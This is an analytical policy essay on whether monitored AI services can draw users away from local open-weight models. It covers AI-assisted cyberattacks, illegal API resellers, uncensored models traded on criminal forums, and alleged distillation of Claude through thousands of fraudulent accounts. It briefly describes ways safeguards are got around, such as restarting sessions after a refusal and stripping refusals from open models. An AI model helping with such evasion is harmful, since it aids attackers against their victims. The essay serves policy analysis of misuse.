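Drawing people away from local models directly reduces deliberate harm only if some of those who leave would have caused it. Criminals use monitored services, resold accounts and open-weight models, but nobody knows in what proportions. The most determined criminals have the least reason to move, because a monitored service has to refuse what they want. A fall in ordinary use could reduce harm indirectly if it left open-weight developers with less money or fewer volunteers, but this effect is probably weak.

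### What criminals use

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combine software that security professionals wrote for authorised testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These resellers provide closed models without permission, so the description covers both uncontrolled models and leaked access to controlled ones. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used each.

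The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw. The attacks were also noisy enough for defenders to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said that many attackers did well enough with older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. If a model refused, they could start a new session and try again. Such attackers have little use for the higher quality of a closed service.

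Other criminals use leading closed services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, by actors including suspected state-sponsored hackers, extortionists, spyware vendors and propagandists. One attacker stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which checking the customer's identity would not have prevented.

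Apart from one case of alleged copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. It credits its safeguards, but criminals also had less opportunity to misuse these models. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic gave Mythos models mainly to approved organisations.

These cases can't show which models criminals prefer, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or novel and sees only what happens on its own services. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, discusses a larger group of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned, 67.3% of which had used AI to write malware. The firm notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

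Evidence about violent extremists has a similar bias. They have used AI as an assistant in more than 30 known plots and attacks, but court cases appear months or years later. Police can also ask a company for a suspect's conversations, whereas someone who used a local model may leave traces only on their own devices. Known cases may therefore overstate how much extremists rely on monitored services.

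Research on criminal forums shows some of what Anthropic can't see. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied three forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building cheap alternatives to the AI services that other criminals sell. Price and convenience evidently matter to some criminals too, but 32 listings are too few to measure how many run their own models.

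Lin and colleagues also identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing the models and training data each came from. That number is a poor guide to criminal demand because it includes models that were never trained to refuse, such as the original Mistral-7B, which had more than 19 million downloads and many ordinary uses.

### What a service can offer someone it must refuse

A heroin clinic can attract heavy users because it gives them heroin, but an AI service that gave an extortionist the attack software they want would contribute to the harm it is meant to prevent. Vetted access doesn't solve this, since a criminal would have to deceive the operator or take over an approved account to get in.

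A service can still help with parts of a harmful project that look harmless, such as translating a letter or fixing an ordinary program. A closed model may do this work better than an open-weight one, especially because removing an open-weight model's refusals can make it less capable. If criminals use a monitored service for such tasks, its operator may notice a pattern, close their accounts and warn the authorities, but until then the service may help them more than an open-weight model would.

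A monitored service may also help people who are unsure whether to go through with something harmful. It can direct them to help, as ChatGPT sometimes does, while an uncensored model on their own computer won't. The Dutch gambling register suggests that some people value being refused, but there is no good evidence on how many people who run uncensored models would also choose to be refused.

### Why local use can fall without reducing harm

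Suppose that 1,000 people run models locally and 10 of them intend harm. A monitored service then improves so much that 90% of the other 990 switch to it. That leaves 99 ordinary users and all 10 who intend harm. The number of local users has fallen by 89%, from 1,000 to 109, without any reduction in deliberate harm.

The share of local users who intend harm has risen from 1% to 9.2%, but this doesn't make any of them more dangerous. More than nine in ten still mean no harm, and some may have good reasons to stay, such as privacy. The 10 who intend harm are still not easy to find, because nobody has a list of local users.

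This example assumes that everyone who intends harm is committed to local models. Some may instead be opportunists who use whatever model is most convenient. The table compares the original assumption with two cases in which five of the 10 move to the monitored service. In the second of these, the service fails to notice one of the five and refuses the other four, two of whom go back to local models.

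| What the 10 people who intend harm do | Local users left | Local users who intend harm | People still getting AI help with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 stay | 109 | 10 (9.2%) | 10 |
| Five move, and the service stops them all for good | 104 | 5 (4.8%) | 5 |
| Five move, the service misses one, and two go back | 106 | 7 (6.6%) | 8 |

Local use falls by about 89% in the last case, but the number of people getting help to cause harm falls by only 20%. Even that may overstate the benefit, because committed users may do more damage than opportunists. If each committed user does ten times as much damage as an opportunist, stopping all five opportunists prevents only 9% of the damage.

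The benefit could disappear if the better service also attracts people who used no AI before. Suppose 1,000 of them join, and 10 intend harm. In the last case in the table, the number of people getting help with harm fell by two. If the service fails to catch two of the 10 newcomers, that number returns to its original level.

Some criminal users are probably opportunists. Criminals have used Claude even though they could download capable open-weight models, and the newcomers on criminal forums needed instructions to set up their own. But criminals' use of a monitored service doesn't show how many users of local models would move to one. If the service became stricter, some of its criminal users might switch to local models. Following banned users to see what they use next would help answer this, but no public study seems to have done so.

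Moving ordinary users to closed services can also cut off criminals' access to open models, if those users then turn off their own poorly secured servers. An attacker who finds such a server, perhaps one of the thousands that Reuters reported on, may be able to use its model without the owner's knowledge.

### Why companies release weights

Lower demand can't remove the copies people already have, but it could reduce the number of new models released, depending on what companies gain by publishing them. Taboga describes open-weight models as expensive products that companies release for strategic reasons. Nvidia, for example, publishes models and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba and Tencent can profit from their models through their other businesses. These companies could keep releasing weights even if few people ran them at home.

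Moonshot AI depends more directly on selling access to its models. Its annualized revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, and it was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. People who run its Kimi models on their own machines don't pay for its hosted service, so Moonshot would lose more from a closed service that took its paying customers than from one that attracted only local users.

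Share prices suggest that companies like this are vulnerable to competition. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax by 17%. Alibaba's fell by less than 1%. Taboga cautions that other news was also affecting the markets then. Moonshot is another open-weight developer, but a cheap closed service could plausibly hurt these companies in the same way.

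Competitive pressure could leave a developer with too little money to train another model, or it could lead the developer to release the weights of its next one to get attention. The second response would fit how some American companies have behaved. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved its GPT-OSS open-weight models partly because they were behind its best closed ones. Meta suggested that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. If companies are more willing to give away models that aren't their best, a stronger closed service could even lead its weaker rivals to release more.

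Ordinary users also bring prestige and unpaid work. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Fewer users would probably mean fewer such versions and fewer people improving the tools that make local models easy to run. Publishing a model would also bring its developer less attention.

Criminals may need little of this work, though. Lin and colleagues found scripts that automate much of the job of making uncensored models, and three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Losing most ordinary users would make little difference if these few contributors stayed. Security professionals who moved to closed services would still write testing software that criminals could misuse. Even a complete halt to new releases would do little at first to hinder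 attackers satisfied with older models.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

A popular closed service can also improve the models available elsewhere, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek.

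Anthropic says the companies got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic linked the activity to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

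The allegations have since grown. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in September. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February. Copying may have become more common, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

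These claims remain unproven. Taboga calls the February allegations contested and notes that no court or other authority has ruled on them. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train Kimi K3, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claims. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the alleged copying to argue for American export controls on chips. Even if the companies sent all of these requests, the number of requests doesn't measure how much of their models' ability came from Claude.

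Taboga gives a reason to expect limits. A model that learns only by imitating Claude sees what Claude did in the situations Claude reached, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose it has a probability *ε* of departing from Claude's path at each step, and the steps are independent. The probability of at least one departure in a task of *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If *ε* is 1%, this probability is about 10% for a 10-step task and 63% for a 100-step task. Imitation therefore works less well for the long tasks that agents do. Closed services can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is probably more useful for training than its final answers.

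But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, which goes beyond imitation. Grades can help a company train its model on the model's own attempts, including its mistakes, so the formula doesn't describe the limits of that method.

Widening access to a model can also make it easier for rivals to copy. Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. A company might use the same kinds of offers to attract people from open-weight models. If the offers were too easy to get, the company could win over some local users but also help its rivals improve the models it was competing with.

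Anthropic also warns that models that copy Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway, so the greater danger there is that copying Claude makes the model more capable.

### Widen access, restrict weights or welcome them

OpenAI and the bank analyst Shrenik Kothari both favour wider sanctioned access, at least for security work, because it would help legitimate users. Neither argument depends on reducing open-weight use. But wider access could also reduce that use by giving people a better tool, and an operator could then watch for misuse. This approach would require no ban and could begin with people who already want the service.

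People who intend harm can ignore sanctioned access, while resellers and rival developers can exploit it. Supporters can reply that helping defenders is worthwhile even if no criminal switches models. That is a good reason to widen access, but it doesn't depend on drawing users away from open-weight models.

Özcan and colleagues instead propose restricting the release of dangerous weights through a tiered system. Developers would publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Unlike a better closed service, this could affect committed criminals, because it would prevent them from getting the next dangerous model.

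Uren's objection to restricting Mythos applies here too, because advanced hacking ability has already spread through open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Restrictions that cover only some developers might send users to the others. But restrictions could still matter for future models that gave much more help with, for example, creating a dangerous pathogen.

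Others see open weights as protection against concentrated power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that full access to a powerful model gives people far more power than a restricted service does, and that if only a few companies had full access, they could become more powerful than governments. Howard would therefore regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a few companies.

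Some later events support this view. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order they had no control over. The NCSC also found that ordinary security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that society can reduce harm without restricting models.

But punishing harmful use requires identifying the person responsible, and local use leaves no record with a provider. Howard expects society to be safer if many well-meaning people can use powerful models to counter threats. That may eventually be true, but Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is harder to believe after the recent rise in attacks, even though the attackers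 used familiar methods.

Supporters of open weights and supporters of restrictions agree on some points. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside testing before release if necessary, and Özcan and colleagues would allow developers to publish models that prove safe enough. They disagree mainly about models whose risks remain uncertain after testing. AI Frontiers would generally let developers release these models, while Özcan and colleagues would have developers withhold them.
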